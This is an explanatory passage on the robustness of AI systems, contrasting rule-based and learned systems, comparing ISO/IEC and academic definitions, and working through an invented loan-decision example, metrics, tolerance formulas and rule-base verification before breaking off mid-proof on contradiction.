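# Robustness of AI systems: maintaining performance under varying conditions, and why its metrics differ by type of system

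## Symbolic and sub-symbolic systems, and how performance is measured

The robustness of an AI system is its ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. Some AI systems apply rules that people have written, while others apply numerical patterns that a computer has extracted from data. The two kinds are vulnerable to different conditions, so it helps to know how each works and what "performance" means before assessing robustness.

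### Facts, rules and an engine

A symbolic system draws conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, describes techniques that "manipulate symbols and structures according to explicitly defined rules". The classic design has a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base stores facts and rules, and the rules usually take the form "if this, then that". The inference engine is a program that finds a rule whose "if" part the facts satisfy, adds the "then" part to the facts, and repeats until no rule yields anything new.

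A toy medical system might have two rules: if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis; if meningitis is suspected, recommend a lumbar puncture. When a nurse enters "fever" and "stiff neck", the first rule adds the suspicion, which triggers the second rule's recommendation. Programmers call this forward chaining. A system can also chain backward, from a question ("does this patient need a lumbar puncture?") to the facts that would settle it, and prompt the nurse for any that are missing. Real programs of this kind have far more rules and are called expert systems because they encode what specialists know about one domain. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, give early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example.

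A doctor who doubts the recommendation can trace it back through both rules to the nurse's two entries. But the system can apply only the rules people wrote, and nobody wrote one for a patient with a fever, a severe headache and no stiff neck, so she gets no recommendation.

### Parameters fitted to data

A sub-symbolic system has no such list of rules. Its behaviour sits in numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by working through data. The simplest case is a weighted sum, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* writes as

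y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the inputs, y′ is the prediction, and b and the w's are the parameters. In Google's example, an amusement park charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro per hour, so a model of the total price has b = 2 and a single weight of 0.5. A training program can learn these values from the prices that past visitors paid. It can start with arbitrary values, compare the model's predictions with those prices, compute the loss (a measure of how far off the predictions are), shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat.

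A neural network works on the same principle at a much larger scale. It passes weighted sums through simple nonlinear functions and feeds the results into further sums, layer by layer. Nobody can read a rule off its millions of parameters the way anyone can read the park's tariff off two.

A model that sorts cases into two classes typically produces a number between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the threshold above which that number counts as a "yes". If a spam filter gives an email 0.72, it blocks the email at a threshold of 0.5 and lets it through at 0.8, even though the model's parameters are the same.

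The meaning of "sub-symbolic" varies. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats it as more or less another name for deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers. The wider sense, which covers any model whose behaviour sits in learned parameters, is more useful for discussing robustness, since small models depend on their data just as large ones do. ISO/IEC add that sub-symbolic systems produce outputs "with a given probability of error", while symbolic ones produce declarative outputs (plain statements, in effect). Symbolic systems can still err, and the toy system above could apply its rules flawlessly yet give medically wrong answers.

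### Two senses of "inference"

"Inference" has different meanings in symbolic and sub-symbolic AI. In logic, and in ISO/IEC's main definition, it means reasoning from known premises to conclusions, as the toy medical system does. Machine-learning engineers use the word for running a trained model. Google defines it as applying the model to unlabeled examples or, for a large language model, generating a response to a prompt. In that sense, calculating that three hours in the park cost 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.50 euros is also inference.

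A note to the ISO/IEC definition of inference extends the term to both activities by allowing a model or raw data to serve as a premise. The European Commission goes further and reads "infers" in the AI Act as also covering the building phase, in which a system derives a model from data. This broad usage helps a law that needs a single definition of AI, but it hides a difference that matters for testing. An examiner can check symbolic inference step by step, comparing each conclusion with the rule that produced it. The steps in running a trained model are multiplications and additions, and a model can get every one of them right and still classify a tumour as healthy tissue. It is therefore safer to call deriving conclusions from facts and rules "symbolic inference" and to call the other activity "running the model".

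### Generalisation, test data and distributions

A trained model is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it works on cases that were not in its training data. Developers cannot measure generalisation on the training data, because a model may fit those examples so closely that it fails on new ones, which is known as overfitting. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the error on the training set systematically understates the model's real error, whereas an independent test set gives an unbiased estimate. Developers therefore divide their data into a training set, which they use to set the model's parameters, and a test set, which they use only to score the finished model. The two sets must not overlap.

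Test data is hard to keep out of very large training sets. Ilievski and colleagues cite work by Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on those published afterwards. Ilievski and colleagues attribute the difference to older test material leaking into the training data, so that the high scores partly reflected memorization.

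Even a clean test set supports conclusions only about cases like those in it. Statisticians make this precise with a distribution, which specifies what cases can occur and how often each kind does. For example, the applications a bank might receive in an ordinary year are like tickets in a drum, with many tickets for common kinds of applicant and few for rare ones. Data come from this distribution if each case is a blind draw from the drum, with the ticket put back afterwards. If no draw influences another and every draw is from the same drum, the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

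The mathematical theory of learning mostly assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). For example, the "probably approximately correct" framework gives conditions under which a model fitted to a random sample will, in most cases, have a low error on further samples from the same distribution. Ilievski and colleagues report that no guarantees are available in the general case for samples from a different distribution, and that statistical methods can be expected to generalise only in areas that the observations cover. Google calls the i.i.d. assumption "the ideal gas of machine learning", because it is useful in the mathematics but almost never exactly true outside it. Visitors to a web page, for instance, may satisfy the assumption over a brief window, but seasonal differences appear over a longer one.

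A hand-written rule applies to every case that meets its "if" part, whether or not anyone has seen one like it, so it needs no training sample. But somebody must be able to write the rule, and Ilievski and colleagues note that knowledge-based methods remain confined to domains where people can formalise a theory with reasonable effort.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

ISO/IEC define performance as a "measurable result" and leave open which result to measure. For a system that answers yes or no, the usual starting point is a table of counts that sets the system's answers against the truth. Google gives one for a model that looks for tumours:

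| | Model predicts tumour | Model predicts no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumour present** | 18 | 1 |
| **No tumour present** | 6 | 452 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, 470 (18 + 452) out of 477, or 98.5%. Precision is the share of the model's "tumour" answers that are correct, 18 out of 24, or 75%. Recall is the share of actual tumours that the model finds, 18 out of 19, or about 95%.

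Accuracy, precision and recall, calculated from the same table, give rather different impressions of the model, and accuracy gives the most favourable one. A program that always answered "no tumour" would be right in 458 of the 477 cases, an accuracy of 96%, but its recall would be zero. Google's teaching material advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare. It suggests recall when missed cases are the more serious mistake, and precision when a positive answer needs to be correct. Developers often cannot maximise both recall and precision, because raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

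All three measures require only the system's answers and the correct answers, so they apply equally to symbolic and learned systems. Other tasks need different measures. For a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error, the natural measure is its reward, the score its designers assign for doing the task well.

### An invented example: two systems for loan applications

Suppose that a bank tries out two systems on the same 1,000 loan applications. The bank, the systems and all the figures are invented.

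System R is symbolic. It approves applicants who have an income of at least 30,000, have never defaulted and have been in work for at least 12 months, and it refuses everyone else. System C is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. It learned from the bank's past decisions, none of which are among the 1,000 applications, and it approves an application when its output exceeds a threshold. A decision counts as correct if it matches the one that a panel of experienced loan officers reaches after seeing the full and true file. Repayment can't be the standard because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Under typical conditions, with complete and honest forms and an economy like that of recent years, System R decides 900 of the 1,000 applications correctly and System C 930, so their baseline accuracies are 90% and 93%.

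R would wrongly reject a careful saver who earns 29,500 and approve someone with a good salary and ruinous debts. C can take savings and debts into account if the form records them and past decisions reflected them, but it will also have learned any bad habits the bank's officers had. C's accuracy is three points higher, but that doesn't settle which system the bank should prefer. If most of C's 70 mistakes were bad loans approved, and most of R's 100 were sound applicants refused, a cautious lender might well choose R.

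A lawyer might add that System R is not an AI system. The AI Act's definition, as the European Commission reads it, excludes programs that only execute fixed, human-written rules without learning, reasoning or modelling, but includes expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge. Three threshold checks look closer to the excluded kind. The classification affects the bank's legal duties, but it makes no difference to an applicant the system wrongly refuses or to how one would test the system.

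The baselines should predict performance on the next thousand similar applications fairly well, since the sampling error on C's 93% is only about 1.6 points either way. But they were measured under one set of conditions and don't show how the systems would perform under others. An applicant may leave the income field blank, and the outcome then depends on how each system's programmers chose to handle blanks. A recession may make 12 months in a job a much weaker sign of security, while R's rule and C's parameters stay the same. Or applicants may find out which answers lead to approval and slant their answers accordingly. Two systems can have exactly the same baseline score even if one would lose five correct decisions under such a change and the other would lose five hundred.

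In practice the bank might use both systems. In *Symbolic & Sub-Symbolic AI*, the computer scientist van Harmelen lists a "performance cliff" as the typical weakness of symbolic systems and unfamiliar data as that of statistical ones, and argues for combining them because their strengths are complementary. In AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, a symbolic problem-solver already calls on a neural network to recognise patterns. Renkhoff and colleagues report a claim by the researcher Kautz that most current autonomous vehicles and robots follow this design, but they note that he names no applications, so the only evidence for "most" is his word. They also describe placing a rule-based checker, or safety shield, behind a learned controller to replace any action that breaks a safety rule. The bank could similarly let System C score every application while one of System R's rules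 blocks anyone with a past default. The division into symbolic and sub-symbolic therefore suits components such as the default rule and the scoring model better than a loan service that combines them.

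## What "maintaining performance under varying conditions" means

### The official wordings

ISO/IEC has defined robustness several times in almost the same words. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), an overview of test methods, defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary of AI terms, uses the same phrase. ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness, uses the milder "under a variety of circumstances". *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) quotes this version, and the US standards agency NIST uses it in its AI Risk Management Framework. The introduction to a later part of the neural-network series (ISO/IEC, 2023) uses "under varying conditions".

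ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a hierarchy of properties that a buyer can demand of an AI system, and it lists robustness under reliability. A draft, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022), used the phrase "level of performance" in its definition of robustness. The online reference arc42 quotes the standard with "level of functional correctness" instead. It also notes that software engineers typically use "performance" to mean speed, which probably explains the change.

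| Standard | What the system maintains | When |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2021) | level of performance | "under any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | level of performance | "under any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), as Jensen and colleagues quote it | level of performance | "under a variety of circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | level of performance | "under varying conditions" |
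| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), as arc42 quotes it | level of functional correctness | "under any circumstances" |

No system performs equally well under "any circumstances". In a note to the 2021 definition, ISO/IEC include hardware failure among the circumstances, but a system that decides loan applications cannot do so on a computer without power. Learned models also face a mathematical obstacle. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point to the "no free lunch" theorems, by which there is always some distribution of cases on which a model's performance drops. "A variety of circumstances" is too weak, since a system could satisfy it by coping with two mild disturbances. Both phrases are usable only when somebody lists the circumstances.

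An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in a NATO paper, had a narrower definition, which compared a system's performance on new data with its performance on its training data. That comparison makes some sense for System C, the bank's learned classifier, although an overfitted model would seem to lose performance even on ordinary new cases. It can't be applied to System R, the bank's three hand-written rules, because R has no training data. The published definition drops the comparison. In the 2021 overview, ISO/IEC contrast atypical data with the data expected in typical operations. Both R and C have typical operations, in which they receive complete and honest forms in an ordinary economy.

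### Four things the wording leaves open

Freiesleben and Grote, two philosophers of science, argue that "robust" is an incomplete description, like "taller". Anyone who uses it has to specify what stays stable (they call this the target), what changes (the modifier), which changes count (the domain) and how much the target may change (the tolerance). In their running example, a model detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. The target could be its accuracy in hospitals, the modifier the distribution of images it receives, the domain the makes of X-ray machine those hospitals own, and the tolerance a few percentage points. In testing terms, the target is usually a performance measure, and the domain is the condition set.

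In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a distance, Freiesleben and Grote require that

d(T, T | do(M) = x) ≤ α for every x in D

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone sets M to the value x, rather than observing cases in which M already has that value. Suppose the bank notices that its systems make more mistakes on forms with blank fields. The blanks may cause the mistakes, or people with complicated finances may be both harder to judge and more likely to leave fields blank. To test whether the blanks cause mistakes, the bank can delete fields from complete forms and run the systems again. A robustness claim is about what would happen under such a change, so it can be true even if nobody makes the change. It is also trivially true if the modifier has no effect on the target, which is why both of the bank's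 systems are robust to the colour of the applicant's ink.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reduce what is left unspecified to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They start with the intuition that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, then ask what counts as small, which output matters and which perturbations to include. Each answer depends on what the system is for, so the researchers conclude that a system can be robust in one setting and not in another.

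Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the performance measure alone. Google's tumour model found 18 of 19 tumours and raised 6 false alarms among 477 cases. If a hospital replaced its scanner and the model then found only 9 of the 19 but raised no false alarms, its accuracy would slip from 98.5% to 97.9%, which most people would call robust, but its recall would fall from 95% to 47%. Tamponi and colleagues give two examples of how priorities differ. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than leaving out several safe ones, while a shop may accept false alerts from a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves.

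ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part of the series, sorts the unusual conditions a system may need to be robust to by whether they fall inside or outside the domain of use it was built for. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background chatter, a cheap microphone and loanwords from English all belong to the domain. Austrian German lies outside it, though a developer may still want to test it so that buyers in Vienna know what to expect. ISO/IEC also treat a change in the proportions of different users as a robustness concern. If half the intended speakers are women and the recogniser is then used by a group that is 80% men, its overall score can change even though it handles each speaker as before.

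### A formula

Let m(c) be the system's performance under condition c, on whatever measure suits the task. Let c₀ stand for typical conditions, so that m(c₀) is the baseline. C is the condition set, t the tolerance, and f a floor, the lowest performance that anyone would accept. The system is robust if, for every c in C,

m(c₀) − m(c) ≤ t and m(c) ≥ f

This formula differs from Freiesleben and Grote's in two ways. First, it counts only losses in performance. Theirs counts changes in either direction, so a system whose accuracy rose from 90% to 97% would break a 5-point tolerance, even though the improvement is harmless. Second, it adds a floor. Freiesleben and Grote instead treat good performance under ordinary conditions as a precondition for discussing robustness at all.

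Suppose the bank sets t at 5 points and f at 85%, and tests its two systems under three changed conditions. Both the bank and the figures are invented.

| Condition | System R (rules) | System C (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (c₀) | 90% | 93% |
| Blank fields on some forms | 86% | 92% |
| Recession | 87% | 90% |
| Applicants slant their answers | 86% | 83% |

R never loses more than 4 points or falls below 85%, so it is robust. C handles blanks and the recession better than R, but when applicants slant their answers, it loses 10 points and falls below 85%. This may be because the bank checks incomes and past defaults against other records, which protects two of R's three rules, while C also relies on fields that nobody checks.

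Together, the two inequalities require m(c) to be at least as large as both m(c₀) − t and f. For R both equal 85%. For C the minimum is 88%, set by the tolerance, because C has a higher baseline. If C scored 87% under some condition, it would fail, even though R passes with 86% under two conditions. A bank that cares only about the quality of its decisions could drop the tolerance and keep the floor. The tolerance is still useful when people have organised their work around the baseline. A bank that has planned for 7 wrong decisions in every 100 will be unprepared for 13, regardless of how other systems perform.

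Jensen and colleagues point out that a change can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do worse. In a recession, for example, a loan form carries less information about who will manage the repayments. They therefore treat robustness as a matter of degree and compare systems that face the same change, while Freiesleben and Grote treat it as a yes-or-no property. The formula allows both, since with t fixed it classifies a system as robust or not, and without t one can report the largest loss, which is 4 points for R and 10 for C. ISO/IEC standards also use both forms, calling robustness an "ability" in 22989 and a "degree" in 25059.

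Test results are less certain than they appear in the table. If the bank scored R on 1,000 typical applications and on 1,000 different ones with blank fields, the sampling error on the 4-point loss would be about 2.8 points either way. The true loss could then be nearly 7 points, which would make the claim of robustness false. Deleting fields from the same 1,000 applications gives a more precise comparison, because the blanks are then the only difference.

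The conditions in the table affect a whole population of applications, but a condition can also be a change to a single input, such as one mistyped digit. For one application, m is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a tolerance of 5 points has no meaning. A tester can instead measure the share of applications on which the decision stays correct under every permitted change, which is the average of each application's worst-case result.

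### Every case, the average, or a stated probability

The formula must hold for every c in C, so one bad condition refutes the claim. There are two weaker readings. Under the average reading, the mean of m(c) over C has to meet the limits. Under the probability reading, m(c) has to meet them with a probability of at least, for example, 95% for c drawn at random from a stated distribution over C.

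System C fails the strict reading. It passes on average if the three changed conditions are weighted equally, because its mean over them is 88.3%, 4.7 points below its baseline. If the bank expected slanted answers half the time and each of the other two conditions a quarter of the time, the average loss would be 6 points and C would fail. Under the probability reading, if slanting became widespread in one month out of twenty, C would meet the limits in 95% of months, which would satisfy a bank that requires 90% but not one that requires 99%.

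A system that passes in every case also passes on the other two readings, the average and the probability, however the cases are weighted. Neither of those two determines the other. For example, a system that loses 80 points in one month out of ten and nothing in the other nine has an average loss of 8 points, but it stays within the limits 90% of the time.

Freiesleben and Grote adopt the strict reading and use it to separate robustness from uncertainty quantification, which estimates how much a result may vary. Uncertainty quantification weights each scenario by its likelihood, so a disaster that almost never happens barely affects the estimate, whereas robustness counts every scenario in the domain equally. Freiesleben and Grote add that for the changes that matter most to a model's performance, such as a new deployment environment, probabilities often make no sense or there is no information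 to base them on. This seems right for the first recession a system encounters, but too pessimistic for something like weather, which has decades of records.

The choice of reading matters most when someone can pick the condition. Applicants who discover what System C rewards will slant their answers every month from then on, not in a random 5% of months, so any probability the bank estimated from past records will be useless. Only the strict reading protects the bank against an opponent who chooses the condition. When conditions arise by chance and each failure does modest harm, an average may be all the bank needs, and requiring good performance in every case could lead it to reject a better system because of an event that never happens.

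Robustness in the strict sense is also harder to establish. If a tester draws 300 conditions at random and the system passes all of them, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of conditions. The test doesn't show how the system performs in the worst condition, which may not have been among the 300. Only an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof can show that. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" in its definition, but several of its statistical methods count a system as robust when its failure rate, or the estimated probability of a violation, stays below a threshold that the organisation has justified in advance. A reader who takes the definition literally could therefore believe that a passing system has met a much stricter requirement than it has.

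### Hard cases

If 60% of applications deserve refusal, a program that refuses every applicant is 60% accurate, both under typical conditions and when fields go blank. Its accuracy doesn't drop, so it satisfies the tolerance, and only the 85% floor excludes it. An accuracy floor doesn't always exclude such programs. One that always answers "no tumour" is right in 96% of Google's cases, which is above most accuracy floors anyone would set. A floor on recall would exclude it, because its recall is zero under all conditions. Its accuracy also depends on how common tumours are, and would be 75% if a quarter of patients had them.

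A system that is bad at everything raises a similar problem. A loan program that decides by coin toss is right about half the time in good years and bad ones, so it literally maintains its level of performance. A footnote in the NATO paper excludes this case, and most authors also exclude it, though in different ways. For Freiesleben and Grote, a model that does poorly under ordinary conditions has more urgent problems than its robustness. The European Defence Agency, in an annex on trustworthiness, cites a longer definition from ISO/IEC 22989, in which systems maintain their performance "as intended by their developers", which presumably rules out a coin toss. The floor in the formula also rules it out, and a tester can check a number more easily than a developer's intention.

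When a system can decline to answer, its accuracy depends on whether the unanswered cases are counted. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 forms lack an income and that System C declines to decide those. It gets 744 of the other 800 right, so its accuracy is 93% on the decisions it made, exactly the baseline, but 74.4% on all the applications. A supplier who reports only the first figure can make a system look more robust by having it answer less often. The bank can avoid this by setting separate limits for accuracy on answered cases and for coverage, the share of cases that receive an answer. Rule-based systems need both limits too, because an inference engine that finds no matching rule also returns nothing. Freiesleben and Grote describe a real case in which a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease had matched certified specialists but could not grade many of the images taken in clinics in Thailand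 because of poor lighting. They count this as a lack of robustness.

If System C passes the 200 forms to a loan officer, who telephones the applicants and decides 190 of the cases correctly, the bank as a whole gets 934 out of 1,000 right, slightly more than the baseline. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC accept that an organisation can achieve robustness in this way. A tester then has to examine whether the software recognises the cases it should hand over. It seems wise to examine the officer as well. In a recession, the system might refer 600 applications to an office with time for 200. Anyone who claims robustness for the software and the people together has to state how many people there are and how quickly they have to respond, and such a claim is little evidence about the software on its own.

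The last case involves a change that ought to alter the answer. One applicant's income really falls from 32,000 to 27,000. She reports it, and System R switches from approval to refusal. If the panel of loan officers, whose judgement is the standard of correctness, would also refuse her now, R is correct. Another applicant still earns 32,000 but types 27,000 by mistake, and R wrongly refuses him too. The two forms can be identical, so no program that reads only the form can be right about both applicants, however good its rules or classifier. The bank could become robust to typing errors by checking payslips. A condition set must therefore specify what changes in the world as well as what changes in the input.

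The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same. In 2020, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19. Freiesleben and Grote note that by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms had become less typical. A model that kept giving its 2020 answers to the same symptoms would have been wrong more and more often, even though its answers were consistent.

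### Neighbouring concepts

Accuracy is one possible value of m under one condition, while robustness concerns how m varies across many conditions. In the bank's figures, System C is more accurate than R under typical conditions but less robust when applicants slant their answers.

Generalisation is closer to robustness, but it concerns new cases from an unchanged distribution. The eye-disease model presumably generalised well to new images like those it had learned from, yet it failed in badly lit clinics. Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" for cases where the distribution changes, which is very close to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote prefer "robustness" because the other term leaves open which distribution the model should handle and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.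 They consider extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the range of the training data, narrower than robustness. It assumes that the relation between the inputs and the correct answer stays the same, which it did not for the COVID-19 symptoms.

ISO/IEC defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". By this definition, the program that refuses everyone is perfectly stable. Jensen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays safe by slowing down when snow covers the road, so its output changes a good deal. They call such a system responsive, whereas an invariant system ignores the change and an adaptive one learns from it. Other things being equal, they expect engineers to prefer invariant systems, which need no time to adjust, but they think responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes. Here too,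 robustness depends on the measure, since a car that drives at the same speed in all weather may have robust delivery times but be dangerous in the snow.

Testers still often measure stability because they can compare outputs before and after a perturbation without knowing which is correct, whereas testing accuracy requires labeled data. This shortcut is harmless when the right answer clearly stays the same, as with a misspelled word in a customer's complaint, provided that the original answer was right. It is misleading when the perturbation changes the right answer, as a real fall in income can.

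Sensitivity has at least three meanings. In everyday technical use, it is how strongly an output reacts to a change in input. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines it as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood when inputs vary. In medicine, it is another name for recall. Sensitivity in the everyday technical sense does not reliably indicate robustness when a threshold determines the outcome. Suppose that System C approves applications with a score above 0.8, and that two applicants both deserve approval. A change of address moves the first applicant's score from 0.81 to 0.79 and the second's from 0.99 to 0.84. C reacts far more strongly to the second change, but wrongly rejects only the first applicant.

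The table accompanying arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* defines reliability as the degree to which a system performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. A loan service could run for five years without a fault on ordinary forms, then misjudge half its applicants in the first recession. It would be reliable under the specified conditions but not robust. Another service could crash every Friday on ordinary forms but, whenever it runs, decide as well in a recession as in a boom. It would be robust but unreliable, which doesn't fit neatly into a quality model that treats robustness as part of reliability. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft makes the relationship less clear by including reliability in its account of robustness, which covers harsh conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability".

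A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024) defines resilience as the ability "to provide required capability when faced with adversity". A note adds that people may require different things of a system during adversity than at other times. Suppose a fire destroys the bank's main computer, and a small backup handles urgent applications within the hour but leaves the rest until Monday. If the bank requires only urgent applications to be handled in an emergency, the service is resilient. It is not robust to the fire, because its performance on the full set of applications has collapsed. A service that ran on two computers and never missed an application would be both resilient and robust.

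### Where authors draw the lines differently

The literature draws these distinctions less clearly. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues summarised about 370 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found the notion of robustness ill-defined. They report that researchers generally define robustness in machine learning as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters. Under that definition, the model changes while the inputs stay the same, as might happen if an engineer rounded the parameters to fit a cheaper chip. Yet most of the work they describe concerns changes to the inputs. The definition also fits System R poorly, unless one counts its limits of 30,000 and 12 months as parameters. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers in computer vision have also used "robustness" to mean performance on a held-out test set, where no condition has changed.

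Systems engineers had defined robustness before machine learning became common. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, includes a 2010 definition, the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This definition has no baseline, so in terms of the formula it sets a floor but no tolerance. The glossary also includes a 2016 definition, in which the system withstands external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality", meaning a tolerance of zero. Neither definition mentions data, so both apply to rule-based systems as well as learned models. But "function correctly" suits a valve or a database better than a classifier, whose makers expect some errors even under normal conditions.

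The disagreement with the largest practical effect is over whether robustness covers deliberate attacks. Tocchetti and colleagues divide the field into robustness against adversarial perturbations and robustness against natural ones. ISO/IEC also include adversarial robustness and place it within the intended domain of use. Jensen and colleagues restrict the term to changes that no adversary has designed, and assign adversarial changes to security or resilience. The bank's System C stays within its limits when fields are blank and when the economy shrinks, and fails only when applicants slant their answers. If the bank regards those applicants as adversaries, C is not robust by ISO/IEC's definition, but by Jensen and colleagues' definition it is robust and has a security problem.

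## Robustness of symbolic inference

System R, the bank's three hand-written rules, became less accurate in the invented recession, although the program worked exactly as before. Symbolic systems often fail this way. Their reasoning is correct, but the facts or rules it starts from are wrong, missing or out of date.

### Soundness and completeness

A knowledge base entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the facts and rules in the knowledge base are true. An inference engine is sound if it derives only conclusions that the knowledge base entails, and complete if it derives all of them. In the toy medical system, an engine would be unsound if it recommended a lumbar puncture based on the fever alone, and incomplete if it derived the suspicion of meningitis but not the recommendation for the puncture.

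A proof of soundness holds for every possible set of premises K, so it is stronger than any test on a sample of cases. But it covers only the step from premises to conclusion. If a nurse enters "stiff neck" in the wrong patient's record, a sound and complete engine will recommend a lumbar puncture for someone who doesn't need one. Performance depends on whether the system's answers are true of the patient, which no theorem about the engine can guarantee.

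A system can also be robust without being sound or complete. In *What Is Approximate Reasoning?*, Rudolph, Tserendorj and Hitzler describe methods that give up one of these properties for speed, where the gain in speed should outweigh the mistakes. For example, if an ambulance dispatcher needs an answer within two seconds, an approximate reasoner that takes one second and is right 97% of the time is more useful than a perfect one that takes a minute.

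The condition set for a symbolic system can include any of these changes:

| What varies | Example in the toy medical system | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The nurse leaves out the stiff neck | No recommendation |
| False fact | The nurse enters a stiff neck for the wrong patient | Needless lumbar puncture |
| Missing rule | No rule covers fever and headache without a stiff neck | No recommendation |
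| False rule | The rule ignores raised pressure in the skull, which can make a puncture dangerous | Harmful recommendation |
| Contradiction | One nurse enters "fever", another "no fever" | Depends on the logic |
| Question outside the domain | The patient has cholera | No advice, or inadequate advice |
| Time limit | The doctor has to act before the engine finishes | No answer in time |
| Fault in the engine | A programmer coded "and" as "or" | Conclusions that don't follow |

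Soundness concerns only faults in the engine, and a soundness proof usually covers the algorithm, which a programmer can still implement incorrectly. Tracing a failure to its cause can be difficult in a large system. In *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) describe a common taxonomy of failures they developed to compare three knowledge systems in the Halo Pilot, a six-month evaluation. They found that its categories still needed to be finer and more precise.

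### Missing facts and missing rules

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so removing a premise never creates one. If a sound system that uses classical logic loses some of its facts, it may fail to reach a conclusion, but any conclusion it does reach is one it would also have reached with all the facts. System C, the bank's learned classifier, lacks this guarantee because deleting a field from a form can move its score in either direction.

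Many practical systems give up this guarantee because getting no answer is inconvenient. They make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as false. This is sensible for an airline timetable, where an unlisted flight doesn't exist, but riskier for a patient's record, where a missing symptom may only mean that nobody asked about it.

Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American tools for checking rule bases, uses four small rules that show how serious the effect can be:

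- if a or b, then p
- if c, then q
- if p and q, then r
- if not r, and d, then not p

Given a, c and d, the engine derives p, q and r, and the last rule never applies. Without c, the engine still derives p from a, but it can't derive q or r. It therefore assumes "not r", combines this with d and concludes "not p". The loss of one true fact has led the system to assert both p and its opposite.

Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, developed at AT&T Bell Labs in 1987, could find such inputs before any user entered them. It works out a label for each conclusion, meaning the smallest combinations of inputs that produce it. The label of p is "a or b". The label of "not r" is "neither a nor b, or else no c", and "not p" requires both "not r" and d. Combining the labels of p and "not p" shows that the rules produce both conclusions when d is present, c is absent, and at least one of a and b is present.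 This method covers every input the rules allow, which no set of test cases does for a system of realistic size. However, the first version handled only rules in propositional logic, which has no variables, and the algorithm can detect but not process rules that depend on one another in a circle.

Missing rules are harder to find. Preece calls a knowledge base deficient if some permissible input should lead to a conclusion but doesn't. If one rule covers P and another covers "not P, and Q", an input with neither P nor Q gets no answer, as with the toy system's patient who has a fever and a headache but no stiff neck. A program can list the inputs that no rule covers, but a doctor has to decide which of them should lead to a conclusion. EVA, a set of checking tools that Lockheed developed from 1986, looked only for signs of deficiency, such as values that appeared in no rule.

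The checkers also report redundant rules, although redundancy can help when knowledge goes missing. Suppose a knowledge base contains the rules that professors have doctorates, that people with doctorates are graduates, and that professors are graduates. The third rule follows from the other two, so a checker will flag it. But if an editor accidentally deletes the first rule, the system can still conclude that a professor is a graduate. Redundancy also means more maintenance, because anyone who changes the knowledge in one place has to remember to change it in the other. Preece treats redundancy as a reason to look more closely, since it may be intentional or harmless.

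A single rule can also tolerate missing findings. One definition of lupus, an autoimmune disease, requires at least four of eleven criteria. A patient who meets six still qualifies if two findings are missing from her file, but a patient who meets exactly four no longer qualifies if one is missing. System R requires all three of its checks, so it can't tolerate a missing finding for anyone.

### Contradiction

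Suppose that the bank's records contain both "Ms Okafor has defaulted" (P) and "Ms Okafor has not defaulted" (not P). Let Q be any other statement, such as "the bank owes Ms Okafor a million euros". Classical logic derives Q in four steps:

1. P, from the records.
2. Not P, from the records.
3. P or Q. This follows from P, because an "or" statement needs only one true side.
4. Q. Since "P or Q" holds and P is ruled out, Q must be true.

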